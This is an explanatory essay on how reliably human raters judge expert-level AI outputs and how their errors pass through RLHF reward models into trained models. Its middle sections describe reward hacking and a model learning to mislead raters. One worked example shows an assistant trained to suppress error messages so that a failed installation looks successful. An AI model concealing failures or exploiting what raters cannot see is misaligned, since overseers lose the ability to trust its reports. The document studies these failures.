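# How accurately people rate AI outputs on expert-level tasks, and whether training data already carry their errors

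## What raters do, and the claim that their judgement is already failing

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. The model can then continue almost any text, good or bad. To turn it into an assistant, developers pay people to compare or score its outputs, then adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. The best-known form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call the people who judge the outputs annotators, evaluators, labellers or raters.

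The method only works if raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Almost anyone can judge a birthday message, but only someone with professional training or long study can reliably check a security-sensitive program, a medical recommendation or a contract clause. "Expert-level" here means tasks that require such training or study to check. Many researchers expect human rating to fail on these tasks once models outperform the raters, and some think it has already begun to fail.

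### From a rater's choice to a training signal

A small programming task shows each step. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, includes a request for a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside a folder named "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checked whether the path started with "/safedir". This check wrongly allows "/safedir-old/passwords.txt", which is outside the folder but starts with the same eight characters. The code still looks right and passes the tests that come to mind first.

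Suppose the model also writes a second, slightly longer answer that compares the path folder by folder and so refuses the file in "/safedir-old". A rater sees the request and both answers, and picks one. The record of that choice is one item of preference data.

Developers collect many thousands of such records and use them to train a second program, the reward model, which scores each answer to predict what raters will prefer. In the usual formulation, if two answers score r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the recorded choices as closely as possible.

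In the next stage, optimisation, the language model writes new answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the kinds of answer that score highly. No rater needs to look at them. Leike (2022) reports in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 50,000 human comparisons for about 300,000 episodes of training. Each human judgement therefore affects training well beyond the pair of answers that the rater saw.

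So does each mistake. A rater who never thinks of a folder called "/safedir-old" may well prefer the shorter function, and the reward model then receives a pair with the wrong winner. If that is a stray slip, other ratings will outweigh it. If most raters miss the same flaw, the prefix check earns the higher score and the trained model will write more of them. (The usual names for the two cases are random and systematic error.)

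### Two versions of the claim

People who doubt that RLHF will last tend to conflate two claims. The threshold claim is that ratings work as long as experts can follow what models produce, and will fail only when models surpass the experts. The gradual claim is that raters already make mistakes on hard tasks, that they make more as the tasks get harder, and that models already learn some of those mistakes in training.

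McAleese and colleagues make both claims in one paper. In the introduction, they expect that models will "soon" reach the point where even seasoned experts cannot reliably assess their outputs. In the conclusion, they say today's models are already past "the point at which typical humans can consistently evaluate their output" without help. The two statements are compatible, since a seasoned expert is not a typical human, but only the second gives a developer reason to worry about ratings already collected.

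The word "point" in the second statement still suggests a single threshold, only set lower. It is more natural to think of a separate point for each pairing of rater and task. A web developer may spot the flaw in the path check at once but miss a subtle error in a statistics routine. Across a whole workforce and range of requests, these separate points form a gradual slope rather than a single threshold.

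If the threshold version is right, experts should judge nearly all of today's outputs correctly. If the gradual version is right, they should already make errors at a measurable rate, and models trained on their ratings should show some trace of those errors. Raters might be wrong quite often without leaving such a trace, because errors in no consistent direction would slow a model's learning rather than teach it something false.

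Jan Leike, the last-named author of the OpenAI paper, has mostly supported the threshold version. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he says that developers can at present simply pay people for answers, but that "eventually that won't be true anymore". By January 2026 he was working at Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) he still described the field as working "on easy mode", because researchers can read and understand what their models write. He also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which fits that picture less well, even though his team spent a good part of 2025 on them. Fuzzy tasks have no clear test of success, so they are where developers rely most on someone's judgement.

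### Leike's case that checking is easier than producing

Leike also offers the main argument against both versions, which is that evaluation is easier than generation. If so, raters can judge a model's work without matching its ability, and their ratings could stay sound well after models overtake them at the task.

Leike's 2022 essay gives varied examples of work that is easier to judge than to do. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to verify but slow to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. He gives detailed figures only for academic peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews together take about 12. Yet separate committees agree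 on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike puts agreement among the people who rated outputs for OpenAI at 70–80%.

He accepts that the principle has exceptions. Encryption works only because some things are easy to make and hard to check, and food supplements are often poor because buyers have no laboratory to test them. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he limits the claim to "a lot of tasks that we care about". He also suggests that when a reviewer may not run a program, perhaps because it could be malicious, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than reviewing it.

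A rater who suspects the flaw in the path check can confirm it in a few seconds with one line of code. A rater who does not suspect it has to establish that no possible input produces a path outside the folder, and a handful of passing tests will not settle that. The mathematical problems in Leike's first example come with a solution that anyone can verify mechanically, whereas a function with a hidden flaw does not. The argument that checking is easier therefore holds for raters who know what to look for, but on expert-level tasks they may lack that knowledge.

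### What GPQA showed in 2023

McAleese and colleagues cite GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") when they say that models have passed typical humans. GPQA is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. The questions are meant to be too hard for a person to answer even with a search engine.

Experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Skilled non-experts working outside their own field scored 34%, even with access to the web, according to *All evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' catalogue of AI tests. Blind guessing would yield 25%, since each question has four options. The best model at the time, in 2023, scored 39%, slightly above the non-experts and far below the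 specialists.

According to Margondai and colleagues, it overtook the specialists' range within about a year. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard for a harder subset of 198 questions, the top model's score was 95.45% on 1 September 2026, and two others were within a percentage point of it. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have little room left to rise. The top model's 95% and the human score of 65% are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis attaches the human scores to the Diamond subset when they describe the wider set of questions. The gap is still too wide for that to change who is ahead.

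GPQA tested how well experts answer questions, not how well they judge whether a model's answer is right. If Leike is correct, they would have done better at judging, perhaps much better. The results show that models now outperform specialists at answering a certain kind of question, but concluding that specialists can no longer judge those answers requires a further premise.

*DeepFact* (2026), a study of the long, source-based reports that AI research tools write, supports the first half of the gradual claim much more directly than GPQA does. The researchers asked active academics with doctorates to each propose six research questions in areas where they had published as first author, and AI tools wrote a report on each question. Each expert then chose the three reports they felt surest about and judged individual claims in them, knowing that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.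 On the claims whose correct answers the researchers already held, the experts were right 60.8% of the time. The researchers deliberately sampled important and risky claims, so the figure is a poor guide to how well experts judge an average sentence in such a report.

### Accuracy, false positives and agreement

Figures like these are easy to misread because studies of raters report different quantities under similar names. Suppose a rater reviews 100 functions written for the "/safedir" request. An exhaustive test has already shown that 60 are safe and 40 are not, and these results serve as the gold labels, the answers counted as correct. The rater accepts 57 of the safe functions and 22 of the unsafe ones.

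Accuracy is the share of all judgements that match the gold label. The rater was right about 57 safe functions and 18 unsafe ones, so accuracy is 75%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts, which here is 22 of the 40 unsafe functions, or 55%. For training, the false positive rate can matter much more than accuracy. A rater who accepted all 100 functions without reading them would still be 60% accurate, but would have a false positive rate of 100% and teach the model nothing about the flaw.

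Agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement, so measuring it requires a second rater but no gold label. If the second rater reaches the same verdict as the first on 90 of the 100 functions, agreement is 90%. Yet both may be only 75% accurate, because both may have accepted the same 20 unsafe functions for the same reason. The agreement figure would not reveal these shared errors. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to such measures, explains that agreement shows whether raters apply a scheme consistently (reliability), but not whether the scheme captures what it should (validity).

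*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) gives a cautionary example. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, once sorted television programmes by how violent they were, using rules written to get high agreement between coders. The coders did agree, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights.

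Another weakness of raw agreement is that it includes agreement by luck. Two raters who each accept 79 of the 100 functions at random will agree about 67% of the time. Statisticians therefore often correct for chance with a figure such as Cohen's kappa, which James defines as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. In the example it is about 0.70. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, so Leike's peer-review figure of 77% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.39. That is a real signal, as he says, but a modest one, and it measures whether reviewers agree rather than whether they are right.

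Raters can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Kraus and Kroll separate noise, such as lapses of attention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that comes from the raters' own beliefs and experience on a question with no single right answer. A single rating can reflect both. A rater who picks an overall winner combines a question of fact, such as whether the function lets a file escape from the folder, with a question of taste, such as whether its comments are pleasant to read.

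### How the choice of items moves the figures

Agreement also depends heavily on the material being rated. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had people and 13 language models classify texts from published political-science studies, such as speeches at the United Nations and the conditions attached to World Bank loans. For two of the studies, they also recruited five subject specialists with doctorates. Each labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least.

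Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on texts that were easy for the models, but only 60% of the time on texts on which the models disagreed. With only two labels, 60% is not far above what random labelling could produce. The specialists and their instructions were the same for both sets of texts. Agreement among three doctoral students who labelled the same texts also fell from 93% to 60%, and it was 87% and 88% on random samples of 100 texts from those two studies. A researcher could therefore report almost any figure between 60% and 93% for equally careful people, depending on how the texts were picked.

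The experiment with specialists was small, used texts that were not AI outputs, and does not show that anyone was wrong. For a different study in the same project, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a vague set of instructions, and the chance-corrected agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Much of the earlier disagreement evidently came from the instructions.

Accuracy also varies with the items. For *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of how well language models judge machine-learning research, validators with graduate-level training in the field compared an original research design with a tampered version. They picked the original in 66% of the items that three baseline models all solved, and in 51% of the items that all three missed. The researchers warn against treating these rates as human performance on the test, because validators could answer "unclear" and the sample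 deliberately contained many hard items. Some of the misses may also be due to faulty items rather than poor judgement. Still, on the 79 items that all three models missed, validators chose the original design 40 times and the tampered one 34 times, with five undecided.

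## Which rater errors training removes and which it learns

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one output to the other. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is still the most common basis for training reward models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

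The formula predicts only how often each answer wins, so a reward model can learn which answer is better even if raters sometimes choose the worse one, as long as the better one wins more often than it loses. Whether the better answer wins that often depends on how the raters' mistakes are distributed.

### Random mistakes shrink the gap and keep the order

Suppose attentive raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a fixed share e of the recorded choices flips at random because people misclick or lose concentration. (This e is not the constant in the earlier formula.) A is recorded as the winner if the rater prefers A and the label doesn't flip, which has probability (1 − e)p, or if the rater prefers B and the label flips, which has probability e(1 − p). The total probability is e + (1 − 2e)p.

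The distance of this new probability from 50% is 1 − 2e times the old distance. When e is below one half, the multiplier is positive, so the answer that was ahead stays ahead by a smaller margin. When e is exactly one half, the probability is 50% for every pair, and when e is above one half, the order reverses.

Random flips increase the number of comparisons that training needs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) studied a variant of RLHF that skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. In *Provably Robust DPO*, they proved that, with a correction for random flips, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible model is at most of the order of 1 / ((1 − 2e)√n), where e is the flip rate and n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes a simplified type of model whose starting behaviour already covers the relevant kinds of answer. Keeping the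 bound the same as with clean labels takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons.

| Share of labels flipped | A 90% preference becomes | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

Experiments follow this pattern quite closely. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a growing share of the labels in a public preference dataset with random ones and trained a reward model on each version. On RewardBench, a test of pairs with a known winner, the reward model was right 80% of the time with a quarter of the labels replaced, 76% with half, 72% with three quarters and 53% with all of them. A random label still favours the right answer about half the time, so replacing three quarters of the labels amounts to flipping roughly 37.5% of them.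 Replacing them all amounts to flipping 50%, the point at which the ranking should vanish according to the formula. The damage was uneven, though, and with three quarters replaced, accuracy was down to 55% on the test's difficult chat questions but still 74% on safety questions.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that flipping a moderate share of labels barely changed which answers reward models ranked higher, but pushed the models' confidence towards 50%, which is the shrinking margin in the formula. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, and the trend the researchers had predicted still appeared, though less cleanly. They suspect that the noise would average out only with more samples.

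Christiano and colleagues designed their method to allow for random mistakes, because a person has some constant chance of slipping even when one option is plainly better. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes e 5%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they did not explain the 10% figure, and estimates the share from data instead.

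Even a consistent rating habit can be harmless. Raters who tend to favour whichever answer comes first will have one error rate when the better answer is first and another when it is second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows mathematically that swapping the answers' positions reduces this case to the symmetric one, with equal error rates. The habit is unrelated to the answers' content, so it doesn't teach the reward model anything false about them.

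### When the mistake goes with the flaw

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of programs, each with one sound program and one flawed one. In 90 pairs the flaw is visible, and raters choose the sound program 95% of the time. In the other 10 the flaw is hidden, like the prefix check that lets "/safedir-old" through, and raters choose the sound program only 30% of the time. On average, 85.5 + 3 = 88.5 of the 100 labels will be correct.

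The remaining 11.5% are systematic errors, whereas about 70% more comparisons would make up for the same share of random flips. A reward model that can tell pairs with visible flaws from pairs with hidden ones will fit each kind separately. It will score the sound program about 2.9 points higher when the flaw is visible, but the flawed program about 0.85 points higher when the flaw is hidden, the gap at which the flawed program wins 70% of the time. Optimisation will then push the language model away from visible flaws and towards hidden ones.

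Collecting more ratings makes this worse. With only ten comparisons of hidden flaws, there is about a 5% chance that six or more come out right and the reward model learns the correct order by luck. With 100, the chance of a correct majority is well below one in ten thousand. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) uses information theory to reach a related conclusion. If human feedback can carry only limited information about what people value, more data alone cannot bring the error below a certain floor. Once an optimiser has learned all the real signal, it may start to fit regularities in the feedback process itself.

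Raters can score 30%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because those who miss a flaw still choose by what they can see, and a flawed program is often shorter or tidier because it leaves something out. If one rater in eight spots the flaw and chooses correctly, and the others prefer the flawed program 80% of the time, then 12.5% + 17.5% = 30% of the choices are right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives another example, a rater who rewards a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

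A more serious objection is that the reward model might not separate the two kinds of pair. If nothing recognisable distinguishes hidden flaws from visible ones, the model could learn a general preference for working code from the 90 visible cases and apply it to the other ten, making it more accurate than its raters. This can't be ruled out, and it is the best reason to doubt that a model learns every systematic error its raters make.

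The evidence on surface features suggests the opposite. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how reward models and similar programs respond to such features in isolation. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The features had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, and the researchers traced the models' reliance on these features to the training data. Reward models can thus learn a cue and weight it more heavily than raters do. The study is about style, however, and doesn't show whether the same happens with technical flaws.

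*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which covers errors caused by raters' working conditions, shows how small such a tilt can be. In its example, preference shifts from 50% to 53%, equivalent to a score gap of about 0.12 points. Hardly anyone would notice this in a sample of ratings, but optimisation favours whatever scores higher, so the tilt can become more obvious in what the model writes.

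Simulation also provides some evidence that consistent distortions do more harm than noise. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) corrupted the human scores used to train a program that combines the verdicts of several AI judges. The program still explained over half of the variation in human scores with random noise in 30% of the data, but less than 40% with systematic distortion in 50% of the data. The levels of corruption differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. One of the distortions was also a tendency to score everything too high or too low, which would cancel out if the same rater were comparing two answers.

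### A separate threshold for every flaw

More generally, suppose a share k of raters notice a flaw and so choose correctly, while the others prefer the flawed answer with probability q. The share of correct choices is then k + (1 − k)(1 − q), which exceeds one half when k is greater than 1 − 1/(2q).

If raters who miss the flaw choose the flawed answer half the time (q = 50%), their votes cancel out on average, and even a few raters who notice the flaw give the sound answer a majority. If 80% of those who miss the flaw choose the flawed answer, more than 37.5% of all raters must notice the flaw to give the sound answer a majority. If all of them choose it, more than half must. The difficulty of seeing a flaw therefore matters less on its own than relative to the appeal of the answer that contains it.

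Suppose models write longer programs and the share of raters who notice the hidden flaw falls from 40% to 35%, while q stays at 80%. Correct choices on those pairs fall from 52% to 48%. If the pairs make up a tenth of the data, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, which most quality checks would miss. But the reward model now slightly rewards the flaw instead of slightly penalising it.

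Each kind of flaw has its own k and q, so it crosses its threshold at its own time. A flaw that only a cryptographer would notice may already have crossed, while an immediate crash may never do so. On this account, both claims from the first section are partly right. Failure occurs at a threshold for any single flaw, but the overall decline is gradual because different flaws cross at different times. Under this arithmetic, a flaw can cross its threshold even if the model is no better than its raters at the task as a whole.

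Training also changes which flaws appear in the outputs people rate. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that overrated features gradually become more common in the feedback data, while underrated ones disappear. Once a model has learned to avoid most visible flaws, a larger share of its remaining flaws will be hidden. If the pairs in the example went from 90 with visible flaws and 10 with hidden ones to 50 of each, the raters' accuracy would fall from 88.5% to 62.5%, even though their skills hadn't changed.

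### Casper and colleagues on what better practice can fix

Casper and colleagues' survey divides the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which only a method other than RLHF could overcome. Mistakes from lack of time, attention or care are tractable, because better working conditions and quality checks can reduce them. The survey classes people's inability to judge difficult tasks as fundamental, along with the possibility of misleading them.

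This sorting doesn't quite match the division between random and systematic error because, as Casper and colleagues note, careless mistakes can be correlated across raters. For example, when the instructions stress that an answer must satisfy certain constraints, many raters may come to prefer evasive answers. Quality checks can catch this only if the checkers don't share the preference.

Casper and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that some problems are fundamental. They describe the distinction between these and other problems as soft, with several borderline cases. They reason that human cognitive capacity is limited, so people cannot be expected to judge superhuman models properly on complex tasks. They also observe that reward models learn what people approve of, not what benefits them, so a model can earn more reward by exploiting the difference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead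 Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which this happened.

They also give an example of how comparisons can lose information. Raters always see that an action of type A is worth 1. They recognise that an action of type B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but miss its value in the other 60% and rate it 0. A then wins 60% of the comparisons, although the raters' average valuation of B is 4. Asking for numerical scores would put B ahead in this case, but people often use rating scales inconsistently.

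### Skalse and colleagues on when an imperfect reward is safe

A reward model is a proxy that a developer optimises in place of what people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a proxy can be trusted completely. It calls a proxy hackable if one way of behaving (a policy) can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

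Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, at least when the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy score while lowering the true one.

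The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, so it averages 0.6 points on both the proxy and the true reward. A second policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, so it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy even though it is worse.

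The first theorem in the paper generalises this. Over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. The same is true when considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. Over a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. Language models generate words partly at random, so the randomised case is the relevant one.

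The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step. Its definition of hackable is very strict, and Skalse and colleagues themselves suggest it may be too strict. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never encounter that pair. They stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice, so the theorem shows only that developers lack a guarantee against it.

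*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting model, and hacking occurs only if optimisation leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. The two definitions give different results for the 100 pairs of programs. The reward model there is hackable in the strict sense, because it scores programs with hidden flaws higher. But suppose the starting model writes the flawed program half the time, producing 50 flaws in 100 requests, and optimisation removes all the visible flaws but makes the model write all ten hidden ones every time. If every flaw does equal harm, the model has improved. It is worse than at the start only if a hidden flaw does more than nine times the harm of a visible one, which is plausible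 for a security hole.

### Lang and colleagues on raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives a gap between the proxy and the true reward from the rater's limited view. Skalse and colleagues do not say where the gap comes from. In the 2024 paper, the rater sees some record of what an AI system did, forms a belief about what happened, and compares two records by their expected value under that belief. The rater's choice follows the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model.

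They prove that if the same behaviour always produces the same record, then even with unlimited comparisons RLHF selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater. A second theorem describes what follows if that behaviour is not also the best one. At least one of two things must then happen. The rater overestimates the system by a larger amount on average than they would the best system, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the system gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less, which they call overjustification. (Their everyday example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting reporting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next.)

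In their main example, an assistant installs the drivers for a graphics card and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The rater sees only a log. Installing the drivers and stopping is worth 1 point, installing both is worth 11, and trying CUDA and failing brings the total to −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure this way lowers the total by a further r points because users object to concealment.

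If a log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have failed and hidden the failure. A rater who gives the hidden failure a probability h values this log at 1 − h(5 + r) on average, and values a log with an honest error message at −4. RLHF therefore favours hiding the error whenever h is below 5 / (5 + r). If r is 5, raters who put the probability of a hidden failure at 40% still train the assistant to conceal. In a small simulation with an artificial rater, the assistant's behaviour changed exactly at the predicted threshold.

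This threshold is like the one for hidden flaws, but it depends on how suspicious the rater is instead of the share of raters who notice the flaw. More suspicion doesn't always help, though. When CUDA is so likely to fail that the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, a very suspicious rater will mark down that honest, sensible choice too, and the assistant learns to attempt the CUDA installation just to have something to show.

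Lang and colleagues also find that a developer who knew exactly what raters believe could sometimes correct for their errors. This fails in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. From the ratings, the developer can then learn only an average value for the two cases, and any number of different rewards fit that average equally well. In four small tests, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it three times, once by luck according to the researchers.

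The theory assumes an ideal rater who holds a belief about everything that might have happened and computes expected values. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic, since real raters are likely to do at least as badly. Casper and colleagues consider a rater's limited view a tractable problem because developers can show raters more, but they add that a rater short of time or attention may in effect see only part of what is on the screen. A rater who reads every line of the path check without thinking of "/safedir-old" has in effect seen only part of it, and showing that rater more code would not help.

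### Detecting shared errors

Even without gold labels, two raters' judgements can be used to find a lower bound on their average error rate. Suppose every item has a correct yes-or-no answer and the raters disagree on a share d of the items. Exactly one rater is wrong on each of those items, and on the rest, both are right or both are wrong. Their average error rate is therefore d/2 plus the share of items on which both are wrong, so it is at least d/2.

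Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three earlier RLHF projects, either between raters or between raters and researchers. If every comparison had a right answer, the average error rate would be at least half the disagreement rate, or 11.5% to 18.5%, because at least one person is wrong in each disagreement. Many comparisons probably had no right answer, since choosing between two answers is partly a matter of taste. The actual error rate can also be much higher than this minimum. The two reviewers of file-checking functions in the first section disagreed on 10% of the items, which gives a minimum of 5%, but each was wrong on 25%.

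A second calculation does reveal shared errors if gold labels exist. A judgement scores +1 if it favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second, and the truth is scored the same way. If each answer is the better one half the time, the correlation between a rater and the truth is the rater's accuracy minus their error rate. If two raters' errors are independent given the truth, the correlation between the raters equals the product of their correlations with the truth. This product rule holds even when raters make one kind of mistake more often than the other, as long as the truth has only two values. A correlation above that product means the raters tend to fail on the same items.

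In the 100-comparison example, two raters are each right 88.5% of the time, so each one's judgments have a correlation of 0.77 with the truth. If their errors were independent, their judgments would have a correlation of 0.59 with each other. The actual correlation is about 0.75, because they agree on 90.5% of the comparisons with visible flaws and 58% of those with hidden flaws, or 87.25% overall. It is higher than 0.59 because both raters find the same ten pairs hard, even though neither has influenced the other.

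The equation can be solved for accuracy using the correlations among three raters, without gold labels, but this assumes that the raters err independently, which is the assumption in question. Applied to three raters from the example, it would put their accuracy at about 93% instead of 88.5%. The test also cannot show whether most raters are wrong on the hard items or just right less often, so someone still has to measure accuracy separately for each kind of flaw.

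Low agreement on hard items also doesn't mean that rater errors will average out. Agreement on hidden flaws is 58%, close to the 50% that coin tossing would give, but 70% of the labels are wrong. The political scientists in Nakamura and colleagues' study agreed 60% of the time on the texts that divided the models most. Guessing could produce nearly that much agreement, but so could specialists who each had a 72% chance of choosing the same label on a given text, whether that label was right or wrong.

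## Programmers checking code against known bugs

How accurately people spot individual flaws is easiest to measure in code. Researchers can run a program to see whether it works without asking anyone's opinion, which they can't do with a medical answer or a contract clause. They can also plant a bug in a working program and see who finds it.

Both methods have limits. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* that arbitrary programs are hard to run at scale because many need particular hardware or software versions and many are only fragments. A program with a planted bug is known to contain that flaw, but it may also contain others that nobody knows about. Planted bugs can therefore show how often reviewers miss a flaw, but they are a poor measure of how often reviewers object to sound code.

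### OpenAI's planted bugs

The 2024 OpenAI paper that contains the "/safedir" example is mainly about CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors in code. To compare it with people, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written. In their example, the request is for a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists, and the original answer builds each list separately. The contractor changes this to use "* n", which looks like a neater equivalent but puts the same list in all n places. Printing the result still shows n empty lists, so the bug only appears when someone adds an item to one list and it turns up in all the others.

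The contractor then wrote an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's code, and this explanation served as the gold label. Contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If it caught the bug every time, they were supposed to plant a trickier one. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, but they say it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the critics and the research team.

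Contractors then reviewed the altered programs without AI help and wrote down the problems they found. They came from the same pool of people who rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline to review a program. They declined only 4%, mostly because the request wasn't in English or was broken. The median review took about fifty minutes. The altered programs in the dataset averaged about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps forty or fifty lines, so the reviewers spent roughly a minute per line.

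Other contractors scored each review from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug. They had an explanation of the bug and did not know whether a person or a model had written the review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues show the human catch rate as a bar without giving a number. Another of their charts shows catch rates of very roughly 70% to 80% for the various models.

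This result is more striking because of how the bugs were chosen. Contractors picked bugs that a model, often ChatGPT itself, sometimes missed, and nobody screened the bugs against human reviewers in the same way. This selection should have put the models at a disadvantage.

Part of the gap between people and models in catching bugs comes from how readily they report problems. McAleese and colleagues found that reviews that list more problems are more likely to catch a bug, and the models' reviews contained far more trivial complaints and invented bugs than the human ones. The gap therefore overstates how much better the models judged code. The contractors still missed the bugs, however, and a rater who misses a bug will not mark the program down for it.

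McAleese and colleagues read some of the human reviews closely and give three reasons for the misses, in order of importance. The contractors listed fewer problems than the models, despite having fifty minutes. They sometimes lacked knowledge the program required, such as how a particular Python library works. Some of the bugs were also hard to spot.

The order of these reasons matters for training because short reviews are easier to fix than gaps in knowledge. A developer can, for example, ask for a longer list of problems or pay reviewers to continue after they find the first one. Gaps in knowledge are harder to fix because everyone who has never used a library is likely to miss the same bug in it. If McAleese and colleagues are right that short reviews are the main reason, much of the error can be fixed. But they present the ranking as their view, and they didn't test it by requiring some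 contractors to write longer reviews.

The planted bugs also differ from the ones that models produce by themselves. The researchers had a second collection of programs with natural bugs, which raters had already found while working on ChatGPT's training data. Contractors reviewed these more thoroughly, and the bugs were less severe on average. That suggests that people do better on real errors than on planted ones. However, this second collection contains only bugs that some rater had caught, so it leaves out every bug that all of the raters missed. One collection is probably too hard and the other is certainly too easy, and a catch rate from either says little about the errors that slip through unnoticed. (McAleese and colleagues also re-examined answers that a rater had called flawless, which gets closer to those errors.)

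They also acknowledge that the programs were short and fitted in a single file, whereas a real bug can span many lines and be hard to explain. They add that some people could surely outperform the models. That caveat is important for judging what the best human reviewers can do, but it matters less for judging what is already in the training data, because the contractors were a fair sample of the people who had produced it.

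In the same experiment, contractors comparing two reviews of a program agreed more when they knew what to look for. They agreed fairly well about which review was better when the program had a planted bug and they had a description of it, but they often disagreed on ordinary low-rated programs from ChatGPT's data, which came with no bug description.

### Choosing the working program

A contractor who fails to name a bug might still prefer the correct program when comparing it with the buggy one, and reward models learn from such comparisons. To measure these comparisons directly, Liu and colleagues assembled 660 pairs of programs for short Python exercises. Each pair contained a human-written solution and a language model's attempt that had failed an extensive set of tests. These errors arose naturally, unlike the planted bugs, but they include only errors that the tests could detect.

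Another 352 pairs differed in speed, which the researchers measured by counting the processor instructions each program used. The last 207 pairs differed in security. In each pair, one program contained a weakness that an automatic code scanner had flagged, and the other was GPT-4o's repaired version, which passed the same scanner.

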